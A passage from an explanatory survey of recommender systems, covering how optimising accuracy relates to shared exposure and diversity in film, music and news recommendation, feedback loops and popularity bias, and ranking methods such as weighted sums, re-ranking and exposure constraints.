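The tests also used plain research algorithms. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) point out in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that recommenders in production typically include diversification algorithms as well. A real film service might therefore do better on commonality than BPRMF did, but it might not, because a service can vary each person's list without showing most people the category in question.

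### Three collections of news

*Informfully Recommenders* compares news recommenders designed for diversity with ordinary ones on three datasets: EB-NeRD, from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet; MIND, from Microsoft News; and NeMig, which consists of German news about migration. It uses smaller versions of EB-NeRD and MIND, with 15,339 and 48,592 test users respectively. Each recommender chooses 20 articles per user.

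The researchers measured accuracy with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a system scores an article the user clicked above one the user didn't click. Random guessing gives 0.5. They measured fragmentation by comparing users with others drawn at random, where a score of 0 means that users got the same stories.

Three of the systems, LSTUR, NPA and NRMS, are neural networks that predict clicks from the text of articles and a user's reading history. Three others use random walks, which find articles by following links between people who have read the same things. RP³β ranks popular articles lower, and RWE-D was used by its designers to diversify recommendations across the political spectrum. The newest is the diversity-driven random walk, D-RDW.

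| System | AUC, EB-NeRD | Fragmentation, EB-NeRD | AUC, MIND | Fragmentation, MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.593 | 0.503 |
| NPA | 0.554 | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.443 |
| NRMS | 0.549 | 0.632 | 0.626 | 0.712 |
| RP³β | 0.565 | 0.582 | 0.532 | 0.709 |
| RWE-D | 0.554 | 0.443 | 0.512 | 0.398 |
| D-RDW | 0.554 | 0.394 | 0.511 | 0.433 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.705 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

Among the six personalised systems, whether higher accuracy went with lower fragmentation depended on the dataset. The six systems make 15 pairs. On EB-NeRD, the more accurate system was less fragmented in eight pairs and more fragmented in four, and the other three pairs tied on accuracy. On MIND, the more accurate system was less fragmented in only four pairs and more fragmented in the other 11. On NeMig, it was less fragmented in 14 of the 15.

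The order of the systems on EB-NeRD deserves little weight, because the personalised systems' AUC ranged only from 0.549 to 0.565 and the figures were published without error ranges. The differences are larger on MIND, where NRMS was clearly the most accurate system and its users' lists were about as fragmented as random ones. D-RDW cut fragmentation from 0.712 to 0.433, but lost about nine-tenths of NRMS's advantage over guessing.

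Comparing only those two systems wrongly suggests that a recommender must lose nearly all its accuracy to provide a common news supply. NPA, an ordinary neural model not designed for shared exposure, had a fragmentation of 0.443 and kept three-quarters of NRMS's accuracy advantage.

Random ranking did well on commonality in the film test, but it was the most fragmented system on EB-NeRD and close to the most fragmented on the other two datasets. It scores well on commonality because it gives everyone the same small chance of seeing a category, but it is fragmented because it almost never shows two people the same stories.

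### How the diversity-driven random walk works

Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, set out to let editors control the mix of articles directly. Their algorithm builds each list as follows:

1. It draws a graph that links every user to the articles they have clicked. It links a new article that nobody has read to the readers of the three most similar articles.
2. Starting from one user, it takes three hops: to an article the user has read, to another reader of that article, and to something else that this reader has read. Articles that are easier to reach in this way get a higher probability.
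3. It removes articles the user has already read.
4. It picks the 20 articles with the highest total probability that also fill the editors' quotas.

The last step is an optimisation problem. Let x(i) be 1 if article i is in the list and 0 if it isn't, and let c(i) be the article's probability from the walk. The algorithm then solves

maximise the sum of c(i) × x(i), subject to the sum of x(i) = 20 and to every quota

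In the experiments, the quotas for each set of 20 articles required three that mention governing parties, three that mention opposition parties, three that mention both, three that mention independent or foreign parties, and eight that mention no party. Separate quotas covered their tone, from negative to positive. If no set of 20 meets all the quotas, the algorithm searches for the largest set under 20 with the same proportions. It can also lengthen the walk, and it fills any remaining places with randomly selected articles.

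None of these quotas requires users to see the same stories. Li and colleagues designed the system for a deliberative idea of democracy, with balanced viewpoints and emotions, so its low fragmentation is a side effect. Scarcity may be part of the reason, since only 0.41% of the EB-NeRD articles mention both governing and opposition parties. If the test pool of about 4,400 articles has the same mix, about 18 articles have to fill three places in every user's list, so two users will often get the same ones.

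Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because other systems filled the same quotas without a similar drop in fragmentation. RP³β, the random walk that D-RDW extends, had a fragmentation of 0.582 without any quotas. Combining the walk with quotas may reduce fragmentation because a short walk reaches only some of the scarce articles, which leaves fewer to choose from. The experiments did not test this explanation. On NeMig, D-RDW was slightly more fragmented than NRMS.

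### Re-ranking for balance

The researchers also applied three re-rankers to the neural models. G-KL and PM-2 reorder a model's candidates to match the quotas that D-RDW uses. MMR picks articles one at a time and favours those that differ from the ones it has already picked. The table gives the fragmentation of the resulting lists:

| Dataset and model | No re-ranking | G-KL | PM-2 | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
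| EB-NeRD, LSTUR | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| EB-NeRD, NPA | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.598 |
| EB-NeRD, NRMS | 0.632 | 0.608 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
| MIND, LSTUR | 0.503 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.594 |
| MIND, NPA | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| MIND, NRMS | 0.712 | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.692 |

G-KL and PM-2 balanced party mentions as intended. On both datasets, they lowered the Gini coefficient for party mentions from at least 0.85 to 0.25, the best value the quotas allow. But two readers can each get a balanced list without having many stories in common. Fragmentation hardly changed on EB-NeRD, and on MIND all three re-rankers increased it for LSTUR and NPA.

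*Informfully Recommenders* also evaluates re-rankers that respond to a simulated user's clicks by holding back similar articles. On EB-NeRD, these re-rankers raised fragmentation for all three neural models, to about 0.66. On NeMig, they lowered fragmentation, and NRMS with one of these re-rankers had the lowest fragmentation of any system on that dataset, at 0.52.

One filter in the comparison is designed to promote shared exposure. Based on a participatory idea of democracy, it gives all users a common set of articles on key issues. Its fragmentation was 0.418 on EB-NeRD, lower than that of any neural model with or without re-ranking. On MIND it was 0.560, higher than that of plain LSTUR or NPA. The researchers did not report an AUC for the filter, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by giving users common articles.

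### What the accuracy figures leave out

The same gap affects the re-rankers, whose AUC Li and colleagues did not recalculate. They explain that a typical session in the EB-NeRD test data offered 11 articles, and the user clicked one. For the diversity scores, however, each system had to choose 20 articles from more than 4,400. Most of those articles had never been shown to the user, so there was no record of whether the user would have clicked them.

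The AUC of the other systems is measured on the articles that users were offered, while their fragmentation is measured on the lists of 20. D-RDW matched NPA's AUC on EB-NeRD, so it was about as good at telling clicked articles from unclicked ones. That result does not show whether readers would have found D-RDW's 20 articles as interesting as NPA's, and this uncertainty matters because the quotas promote kinds of article that are rare in the data. There is clearer evidence of an energy saving, as the researchers estimate that preparing D-RDW took less than 1% of the energy needed to train any of the neural models.

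## Why optimising accuracy can work against social goals, and when it does not

In the tests on films, music, books and news, accuracy conflicted with shared exposure in some datasets but not in others. These mixed results suggest that accuracy scores do not measure shared exposure, so whether the two goals conflict depends on the data, the algorithm and how long a system has been learning from its own recommendations.

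### A sum with no term for sharing

A recommender that maximises average utility can pick each user's list separately, because the utility one user gets doesn't depend on what others see. Tiny differences in predicted taste can therefore send people to different films. Suppose Maria would enjoy film A with probability 0.80 and film B with probability 0.79, while Tom's figures are the other way round. The recommender would show each of them their favourite, for a total utility of 1.60, rather than show both of them film A, for a total of 1.59.

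A designer who cares about sharing could add a term for it:

Total value = utility for Maria + utility for Tom + λ × (films they have in common)

If λ is above 0.01, it is best to show them the same film. Maximising an accuracy score amounts to setting λ to zero, so the system shows them different films for a gain in utility of less than 1%.

The same score can also produce shared exposure by accident. If Tom's probabilities matched Maria's, both would get film A. The amount of shared exposure under an accurate recommender therefore depends on how similar users' predicted tastes are, and those predictions come from records that earlier recommendations and publicity have influenced.

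### Records of what was already popular

Suppose two films would each please half the people who saw them, but a service has shown film A to 1,000 users and film B to 100. Its log contains 500 likes for A and 50 for B. An evaluator who hides a fifth of each film's likes for an offline test hides 100 for A and 10 for B. A recommender that puts A at the top of every list will find ten times as many hidden likes as one that puts B there, even though users are equally likely to enjoy either film.

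*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) warns that such tests favour systems similar to the one that produced the data. Its example is MovieLens, the source of the ratings in Ferraro and colleagues' film test. The MovieLens website recommends films by collaborative filtering, so collaborative filters will probably score higher on its data than they should. The film test may therefore have overstated the advantage of BPRMF, a collaborative filter.

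This is one source of popularity bias, a term that researchers use in several ways. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon Music, sort out the meanings in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*. Some measures record how popular the recommended items are on average, and others, such as the Gini coefficient, concern concentration across the catalogue. Popularity lift compares the recommendations with what the user has chosen before:

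Popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the user's history) / (average popularity of items in the user's history)

If the films Maria has watched average 200 viewers and the films recommended to her average 500, her popularity lift is 1.5. A fan of blockbusters could get the same recommendations and have a lift close to zero. Popularity lift is the only one of these measures that can show when recommendations don't match a user's taste.

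Schirmer and colleagues correct popularity bias for each user separately. Their method estimates how popular the user's usual choices are and adjusts the model's internal calculations to match, without retraining the model. On several datasets, it brought recommendations closer to each user's taste for popular or niche items while preserving recommendation quality. Some popularity bias is therefore an error that engineers can remove without making recommendations less accurate. Removing it would probably reduce shared exposure, however, because people with niche tastes would see fewer popular items.

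### How recommendations become training data

When a service retrains its recommender, the new data include choices that the old recommendations influenced. Suppose film A has 500 likes and film B has 50, and the service shows film A to the next 1,000 users. Half of them like it, so film A now has 1,000 likes while film B still has 50. Nobody's taste has changed, but the next model trains on even stronger evidence for film A.

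Chaney and colleagues gave an early account of this feedback loop. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in each round. Each user picked the item with the highest value of

(expected enjoyment) × (rank)^−0.8

so an item at rank 5 had to promise about 3.6 times as much enjoyment as the item at rank 1 before a user would choose it. The researchers tested popularity ranking, matrix factorisation, and recommenders that used item content or friends' choices. For comparison, they added a random ranking and an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. After ten rounds of start-up, the systems retrained in every one of the next 90 rounds.

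The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index of the items the two had consumed. Every system except the random one made these pairs more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. When the systems trained only once, the extra similarity soon disappeared, which suggests that repeated retraining caused it. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most of all under popularity ranking. The users who got the least utility tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of their most similar user.

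In this simulation, the loop increased what users had in common by steering some of them away from items they would have preferred. A preliminary attempt at weighting the data to offset the influence of past recommendations raised utility and reduced the similarity.

The loop can also turn luck into lasting popularity. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), simulated users reacted to posts at random, so no post deserved more attention than another. Early engagement still predicted later exposure almost perfectly under a global popularity ranking, but not at all under collaborative filtering. A popularity ranking may therefore give a population a common culture based on little more than which items got a few early clicks.

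Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach made a broader comparison in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, testing eight personalised algorithms and a popularity baseline on four datasets over 50 rounds of retraining. Their simulated users chose at random from 30 recommendations, so any growing concentration came from the recommenders rather than from users preferring popular items. Aggregate diversity fell under nearly every algorithm. The average popularity of recommended items also rose faster than it would have with random recommendations.

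Two of the most accurate algorithms, iALS and EASE, covered relatively little of the catalogue and almost never recommended the least popular items. But iALS also tended to avoid the most popular items, so an accurate system does not have to favour them.

Accuracy does not reliably predict how much a system concentrates consumption. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that most recommenders reduced the diversity of what users collectively consumed, by up to 28%, as users relied on them more. The exception was the most accurate system, a neural network called NeuMF. With NeuMF, diversity fell at first as reliance grew, but returned to about its original level when users always followed the recommendations. Holzleitner and colleagues also found that NeuMF covered much of the catalogue, but in their tests its accuracy was at best middling. An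 algorithm's design may therefore affect concentration more than its accuracy does.

The conclusion can also depend on when consumption is measured. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners who sometimes followed recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves. At the end of the simulation, individual consumption could look more varied in populations that relied more on recommendations. But at any fixed level of reliance, it became less varied over time, with every recommender on both datasets. Comparing populations only at the end would have wrongly suggested that recommenders were steadily widening people's tastes.

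### Better information can leave less in common

The loop's effect on what users share is separate from its effect on the variety of each person's choices. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measured both in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. They simulated 1,000 users who each chose one item per round for 100 rounds. Every item had a quality, q, and a position on a genre scale, g. A user whose preferred position was p got

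utility = q − |p − g|

Users had only rough impressions of items' quality and genre, and recommenders gave them more information. Recommenders that used past consumption pulled everyone towards the middle of the genre scale, where most users' tastes and the most-consumed items lay. Users' average choices became more alike, but the range of genres a typical user consumed hardly changed.

When users knew the true quality and genre of every item, they picked good items close to their own tastes, and their average choices differed more than they did without recommendations. In this model, removing the errors behind popularity bias serves individuals better but leaves them with less in common. Cleaner data would therefore not resolve the conflict between utility and shared exposure, and could make it worse.

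The model places all tastes on a single scale and compares users' average genres rather than the particular items they chose, so it supports this conclusion only in broad terms. The conflict was less severe in the model when the recommender promoted the most-consumed items within each genre. Users' average choices then moved closer together, and each person's range grew wider.

### Fifteen rounds with generative recommenders

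Yang and colleagues ran a simulation in 2026 to test whether newer recommenders get caught in the same loop. They used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to play 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys. They generated each shopper's profile from a real customer's history. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered every shopper five products, the shopper picked one, and the recommender retrained on the result. Every five rounds, the language model revised the shoppers' profiles based on their choices.

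Two of the recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, score each product directly. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, are generative. They represent each product by a short code and generate the code one part at a time, usually from broad to fine distinctions, much as a postcode narrows down an address. The table shows how much shoppers' lists overlapped after 15 rounds, and how unevenly the systems spread exposure among toys:

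| System | Mean Jaccard, office products | Mean Jaccard, toys | Gini for toys, first round | Gini for toys, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Exposure became more concentrated under all four systems. For office products, every Gini coefficient ended between 0.966 and 0.993. The variety of categories in each shopper's list also fell in most cases, with the fastest early drops under SASRec and Mamba4Rec. But under OneRec, variety across the most specific toy categories stayed at about one and a half times its starting level.

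Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less likely to make users' lists alike. The office results support this, but in the toys results OneRec ended with the highest overlap between users' lists of the four recommenders, after peaking at 0.103 in the fourth round.

TIGER had the most uneven exposure for toys but the least overlap between shoppers' recommendations. Both can happen because the Gini coefficient rises when a system leaves out most of the catalogue, whereas overlap depends mostly on how many people get the few most common items. If a system divided its recommendations evenly among 3% of the toys (about 360), the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, but two shoppers with five toys each would share only 0.07 toys on average. The loop can therefore greatly reduce the number of items recommended without giving people much in common.

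Over the rounds, the generative system TIGER recommended office products from fewer broad regions of the catalogue, but still offered different products within them. The ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last, while the finest part of the code kept most of its variety. Larger generative models narrowed less. At the end of the toy simulation, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters was using 233 different codes at the finest level, compared with 70 for a version with 0.5 billion.

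How the codes were built also mattered. Codes based on customers' past behaviour made TIGER narrow more on office products than codes based on product descriptions did, probably because behaviour carries popularity bias into the codes. For toys, the effect was partly reversed under OneRec.

The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real ones, so the numbers are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting what would happen in a real shop. They also did not set out to compare the systems' accuracy. The simulation shows that systems trained to predict the next choice can narrow over time, but not that more accurate systems narrow more.

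### What creators learn from ranking

These simulations treat the supply of items as given, but people decide what to make partly by seeing what does well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that engagement ranking works as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes.

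Most experiments on feeds would miss this effect. If researchers give half the participants a different ranking for three months, both halves still choose from the same pool of posts, and creators respond to the platform as a whole. As Clementson points out, there could therefore be serious long-term risks even though findings about short-term persuasion are mixed.

The evidence that creators adapt is suggestive but mostly indirect. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) examines the effect of platforms usually showing how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it. In simulations of people who learn from such feedback, opinions were generally more extreme when dislike counts were missing. Twitter data and online experiments supported the simulations' main assumptions. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which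 some creators changed what they made because they believed that algorithms favour provocative content, and such beliefs can change what content is available even if they are wrong.

*CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who revised their documents over 20 rounds to get a higher ranking from a language model. The features that helped a document rank well became less aligned with independent judgments of quality, although the size of the effect varied a lot across the six subject areas. The ranker never changed, so the shift came entirely from the creators' revisions. The experiment does not show that existing search engines or feeds have this effect.

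Because creators respond to recommendations, pursuing a social goal can also reduce utility less than it first appears to. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform shows some viewers content that is not good enough to be worth their attention. Their attention encourages creators to produce better work, which benefits viewers who value it more, so giving each viewer the best match available today is not the best way to serve viewers as a group.

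The same reasoning could apply to West African films. If a service shows them only to existing fans, their makers have a small audience and, since platforms usually pay by consumption, a small income. The added income from wider exposure might fund more and better films, and promoting those would reduce utility less. A Pareto frontier based on today's catalogue leaves out this possibility. The improvement may not happen, though, because guaranteed exposure could also weaken the filmmakers' incentive to improve.

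### When a user will watch only one film

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that part of the conflict between accuracy and variety comes from how accuracy is scored. Precision gives credit for every relevant film in a list, even though someone choosing a film for the evening will watch only one.

Suppose Maria wants a comedy tonight with probability 0.6 and a drama with probability 0.4, and the system can't tell which. Each film of the right genre has a 50% chance of appealing to her, independently of the others, and films of the wrong genre have none. In a list of a comedies and b dramas, the average number of films that appeal to her is

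0.6 × 0.5 × a + 0.4 × 0.5 × b = 0.3a + 0.2b

A comedy always adds more than a drama, so the five-film list with the highest expected precision contains only comedies.

If Maria watches one film, what matters is whether at least one film appeals to her. When she wants a comedy, all the comedies fail to appeal with probability 0.5^a, and the same goes for dramas. Her chance of finding something to watch is therefore

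0.6 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^b)

| Comedies | Dramas | Expected precision | Chance of finding a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.581 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.675 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.388 |

Replacing two of the five comedies with dramas lowers expected precision by 13% but raises Maria's chance of finding a film from 58% to 82.5%. An evaluator who looked only at precision would count the added diversity as a loss, even though Maria benefits from it.

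The reason is diminishing returns, since each extra comedy helps only if the earlier ones did not appeal. The first comedy adds 0.30 to her chance of finding a film, the second adds 0.15 and the third 0.075. The first drama adds 0.20 and the second 0.10. Choosing the largest remaining gain each time produces the order comedy, drama, comedy, drama, comedy.

The best mix depends on how much films of the same genre differ in value. Peng and colleagues show that in several cases the share of each genre in a long list should be proportional to its probability raised to some power γ. For Maria's tastes, this gives:

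| Value of films in the genre she wants | γ | Comedies | Dramas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each film appeals or doesn't, with equal chances | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| Exponential, with high values increasingly rare | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Heavy-tailed, with a few films far better than the rest (Pareto, α = 2) | 2 | 69% | 31% |

In the exponential case, the genres appear in proportion to her tastes. This matches calibration, a standard that the Netflix researcher Harald Steck had proposed for other reasons. In the heavy-tailed case, another comedy might be exceptional, so it is worth continuing to add comedies.

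The best list can even contain more of the genre she wants less often. If she liked half of all comedies but only one in five dramas, about 76% of a long list should be dramas, because she would need more of them to find one she liked. Peng and colleagues compare this to grocery shops, which give more space to ice cream than to milk, although more customers want milk.

Their model assumes that a user wants exactly one genre at a time, and many of its results hold only for long lists. They present it as a partial explanation of the trade-off. The model fits an older experimental result. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) describes a hybrid of an accurate algorithm and one that favours novel items. Tuning the mix improved both accuracy and diversity on three datasets.

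### Varied lists without shared films

Counting only the film that Maria will watch makes her list more varied, but it does not make her list share more films with Tom's, because the objective still considers one user at a time. If Tom has the same tastes, his best list also contains three comedies and two dramas, and it is just as good for him if all five films differ from hers.

The change can move overlap in either direction. Suppose the service keeps one ranking of films per genre and always takes films from the top. Maria's tastes stay the same, while Tom's vary:

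| Tom's tastes | Films in common if lists maximise precision | Films in common if lists assume one film watched |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy 0.6, drama 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drama 0.6, comedy 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Comedy 0.6, horror 0.4 | 5 | 3 |

Variety gives Maria and Tom more films in common when they have the same interests in a different order, but fewer when their second interests differ. This fits the 2022 film test, where α-NDCG, which also rewards variety within a user's tastes, was no better a guide to commonality than ordinary NDCG.

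Individual utility could include some of the value of shared exposure if people enjoy a film more because their friends have seen it. An evaluator would then have to score Maria's and Tom's lists together, which standard measures don't do. But even a perfect measure of what Maria and Tom each enjoy would leave out any benefit to society as a whole, such as Hall's hope that the whole population would know more about the lives of ethnic minorities.

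## Methods for ranking with several objectives

Ranking for a social goal usually requires a social score for each item, a number that represents how much showing the item serves that goal. The system combines this score with the item's relevance, which is its predicted value to a particular user.

### Where a social score comes from

In their film tests, Ferraro and colleagues used the simplest kind of social score, which records only whether a film belongs to a promoted category. News organisations have tried finer scales.

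At the public broadcaster Swedish Radio, journalists score stories on general news value and on "SR values", which reflect the broadcaster's mission, such as reporting from the scene and including the people affected. LSE's *This Swedish radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020) describes how these scores set the order of stories on the website and in the audio app. A significant story with high SR values might start at 25 points and go to the top. Its score starts to fall immediately, and a couple of hours later a new story with average SR values overtakes it.

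The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reports Swedish Radio's own analysis of 32,600 clips, in which stories that did well on both counts had 30–40% higher listenership. This is encouraging, but the algorithm also gives such stories better positions, which would attract listeners by itself. *Managing Public Service*, based on observation and interviews with managers, found that the project also generated data about journalists' internal work. Journalists who know that managers see the scores have a reason to rate stories generously.

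*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) reports that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched. NPO uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. However, only people who chose a programme rate it, so the score leaves out the views of people who didn't watch.

Meese and Herbertson propose a nationally representative survey to avoid this problem. They would collect a month of articles from a large Australian news site and group them by features of their headlines, such as how famous the people named are, how emotional the wording is and how surprising the phrases are. Respondents would rate a sample from each group for personal and public interest, and a model would extend the ratings to other articles. They had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal.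 Extending the ratings may be the weak point, since fame, emotion and surprise are better clues to whether a headline attracts attention than to whether the story matters.

A language model can score every article without a survey. European public broadcasters use one to rate articles for cross-border relevance, constructive outlook, diversity of voices and depth, according to a one-page description from YepNews. Such scores contain errors, and people may also disagree about the right answer. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a language model label whether each of 300 videos was conspiratorial or extreme. It caught 88% of the videos that human annotators had finally judged problematic, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two main annotators had agreed only moderately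 before a third person resolved their differences.

### Weighted sums

The most direct way to use a social score is to add it to relevance:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × social value

The system sorts by this score. λ runs from 0, where only relevance counts, to 1, where only social value does. Here is what happens to the four films from the frontier example when Maria's list has two places:

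| λ | A (0.9, 0) | B (0.8, 0) | C (0.7, 1) | D (0.2, 1) | Maria's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A, B |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.28 | A, C |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.44 | C, A |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | C, D |

C replaces B when λ reaches about 0.09, and D replaces A at about 0.41. The selected films stay the same between those values, then a tiny increase in λ at the second value cuts utility from 1.6 to 0.9. The change is smoother across a large population because different users' lists switch at different values.

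The right λ also depends on the scale of the relevance scores. If engineers retrained the model and every relevance score doubled, C would not replace B until λ reached 0.17. A service that had set λ to 0.1 would unintentionally drop the promoted film.

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise altogether. Suppose an operator has to choose between three whole systems:

| System | Utility | Social value | Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.28 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
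|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.7 | 0 | **1.36** | **1.22** | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Social | 0.9 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.21 | **1.23** | **1.34** |

The middle system is on the Pareto frontier, but no value of λ selects it. It beats the accurate system only if a unit of social value is worth more than 0.5 units of utility, and it beats the social system only if that unit is worth less than 0.3, so it cannot beat both. As λ rises, the choice therefore jumps from the accurate system to the social system at about 0.29. An operator who instead required at least one unit of social value, and then maximised utility, would choose the middle system.

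Missing the middle system may not matter if only averages count. Running the accurate system for half the users and the social system for the other half gives an average utility of 1.3 and an average social value of 1, which is better than the middle system. But half the users would then get nothing of social value, which is a failure if the goal is commonality.

### When sorting by score fails

Sorting by relevance produces the list with the highest utility because utility is a sum in which each item's contribution depends only on its own relevance and rank. Many social goals, by contrast, depend on the whole list.

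Suppose three films are equally relevant to Maria, one by a woman and two by men, and the goal is to give the two groups the same average exposure. With γ at 0.8, the three ranks have exposures of 1, 0.8 and 0.64:

| Order | Exposure of the woman's film | Average exposure of the men's films | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, man, man | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Man, woman, man | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
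| Man, man, woman | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The woman's film belongs in the middle. A score based on relevance and the director's gender gives both men's films the same value, so it can only put hers at the top or the bottom. An engineer could adjust the scores of these films to put hers in the middle, but the same adjustment would fail for another user whose candidates included two men's films that the adjusted scores rank above hers.

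Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove a general version of this in *Scoring Is Not Enough*. For a common measure of unfairness between two groups and typical position weights, in some cases no scoring function achieves the best trade-off between utility and fairness. This holds even if the function uses the true relevance of every item and suits the mix of candidates users will get. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't remove the problem.

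The alternative is to predict relevance first and then build each list with the social goal in mind. Greedy re-ranking does this one place at a time. The version that Singh and colleagues tested sorts each group by relevance, compares the best remaining item from each, and picks the one that gives the best trade-off for the list so far. In the example, it would start with a man's film, which leaves a gap of 0.5 between the group averages, while starting with the woman's film would leave a gap of 1. It would put the woman's film second, which gives the best order.

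Greedy re-ranking can miss a better list because a choice that looks good at rank 1 can rule it out. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial lists. It extends each one, keeps the best few, and repeats until the lists are full.

Singh and colleagues compared these methods on artificial lists of eight items, short enough to check all 40,320 possible orders. The best possible scoring function fell clearly short of the true frontier. Greedy re-ranking came close to it when utility had more than half the weight, and beam search with four partial lists stayed close when fairness had more weight. On lists of ten criminal defendants, ranked by predicted risk and grouped by race, both methods generally achieved better trade-offs than a trained scoring model. These tests cover only fairness within a single list.

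### Interleaved promotion

Ferraro and colleagues used a simpler form of re-ranking to find out whether existing recommenders could achieve higher commonality. It needs a finished personal ranking and a set of promoted categories, and works as follows:

1. For each category, it lists the films in the order in which they appear in the user's personal ranking.
2. It combines these into one promoted list by taking a film from each category in turn.
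3. It fills each place in the final list from the top of the personal ranking with probability p, and otherwise from the top of the promoted list.
4. It removes the chosen film from the list it came from and moves on to the next place.

Users get their original rankings when p is 1. Lowering it to 0 gives them only promoted films, but still the ones that suit them best within each category.

In the film test, NDCG fell smoothly as commonality rose. In most cases, an algorithm that started with a higher NDCG than another kept its lead at every level of commonality, so a developer could usually pick the most accurate algorithm first and add promotion afterwards. But some less accurate algorithms overtook others once promotion began. Ferraro and colleagues think this may be because the original rankings had under-exposed films that users would like.

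The paper presents the method as a proof of concept. One weakness is that it places promoted films at random. With p at 0.8, a ten-film list has two promoted films on average, but about a third of users would have none in their first five places. Reserving every fifth place would promote the same number of films on average and give every user one in the first five.

### Minimum exposure as a constraint

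A designer who uses a weight or a promotion probability chooses the strength of the intervention and then measures how much exposure it produces. With a constraint, the designer chooses the amount of exposure directly, and the system finds the rankings that provide it with the smallest loss of utility.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, set out the standard formulation. Even ten items can appear in 3.6 million orders, so checking every ranking for every user is impractical. Instead, the system chooses probabilities. Let x(u, k, i) be the probability that user u gets item i at rank k, let r(u, i) be the item's relevance and let a(k) be the chance that the user sees rank k. The problem is then to

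maximise the sum, over all users, ranks and items, of a(k) × r(u, i) × x(u, k, i)

subject to three conditions. Each user's probabilities for a given item add up to 1 over the ranks, and those for a given rank add up to 1 over the items. The last condition sets the floor:

average over users of (the sum, over ranks and items in the group, of a(k) × x(u, k, i)) ≥ ε

The objective and constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The solution is a table of probabilities for each user. Any such table is a mixture of ordinary rankings (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem), so the system can draw one of them at random each time the user visits.

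For Maria's four films, suppose the floor is 1.5 units of social value and she gives both places equal attention. The best policy shows her A + C half the time and C + D the other half, for an average utility of 1.25. Without randomisation, it would have to show her C + D every time, for a utility of 0.9. But the randomised policy meets the floor only on average, so half her visits provide less than 1.5 units.

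The floor also holds only on average across users, which is more serious for shared exposure. Suppose Maria and Tom each get one film. A West African film has a relevance of 0.9 for Maria and 0.3 for Tom, and the alternative has 0.8 for both:

| Rule for the West African film | Maria's exposure | Tom's exposure | Total utility | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Average exposure of at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 |
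| At least 0.5 for each user | 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

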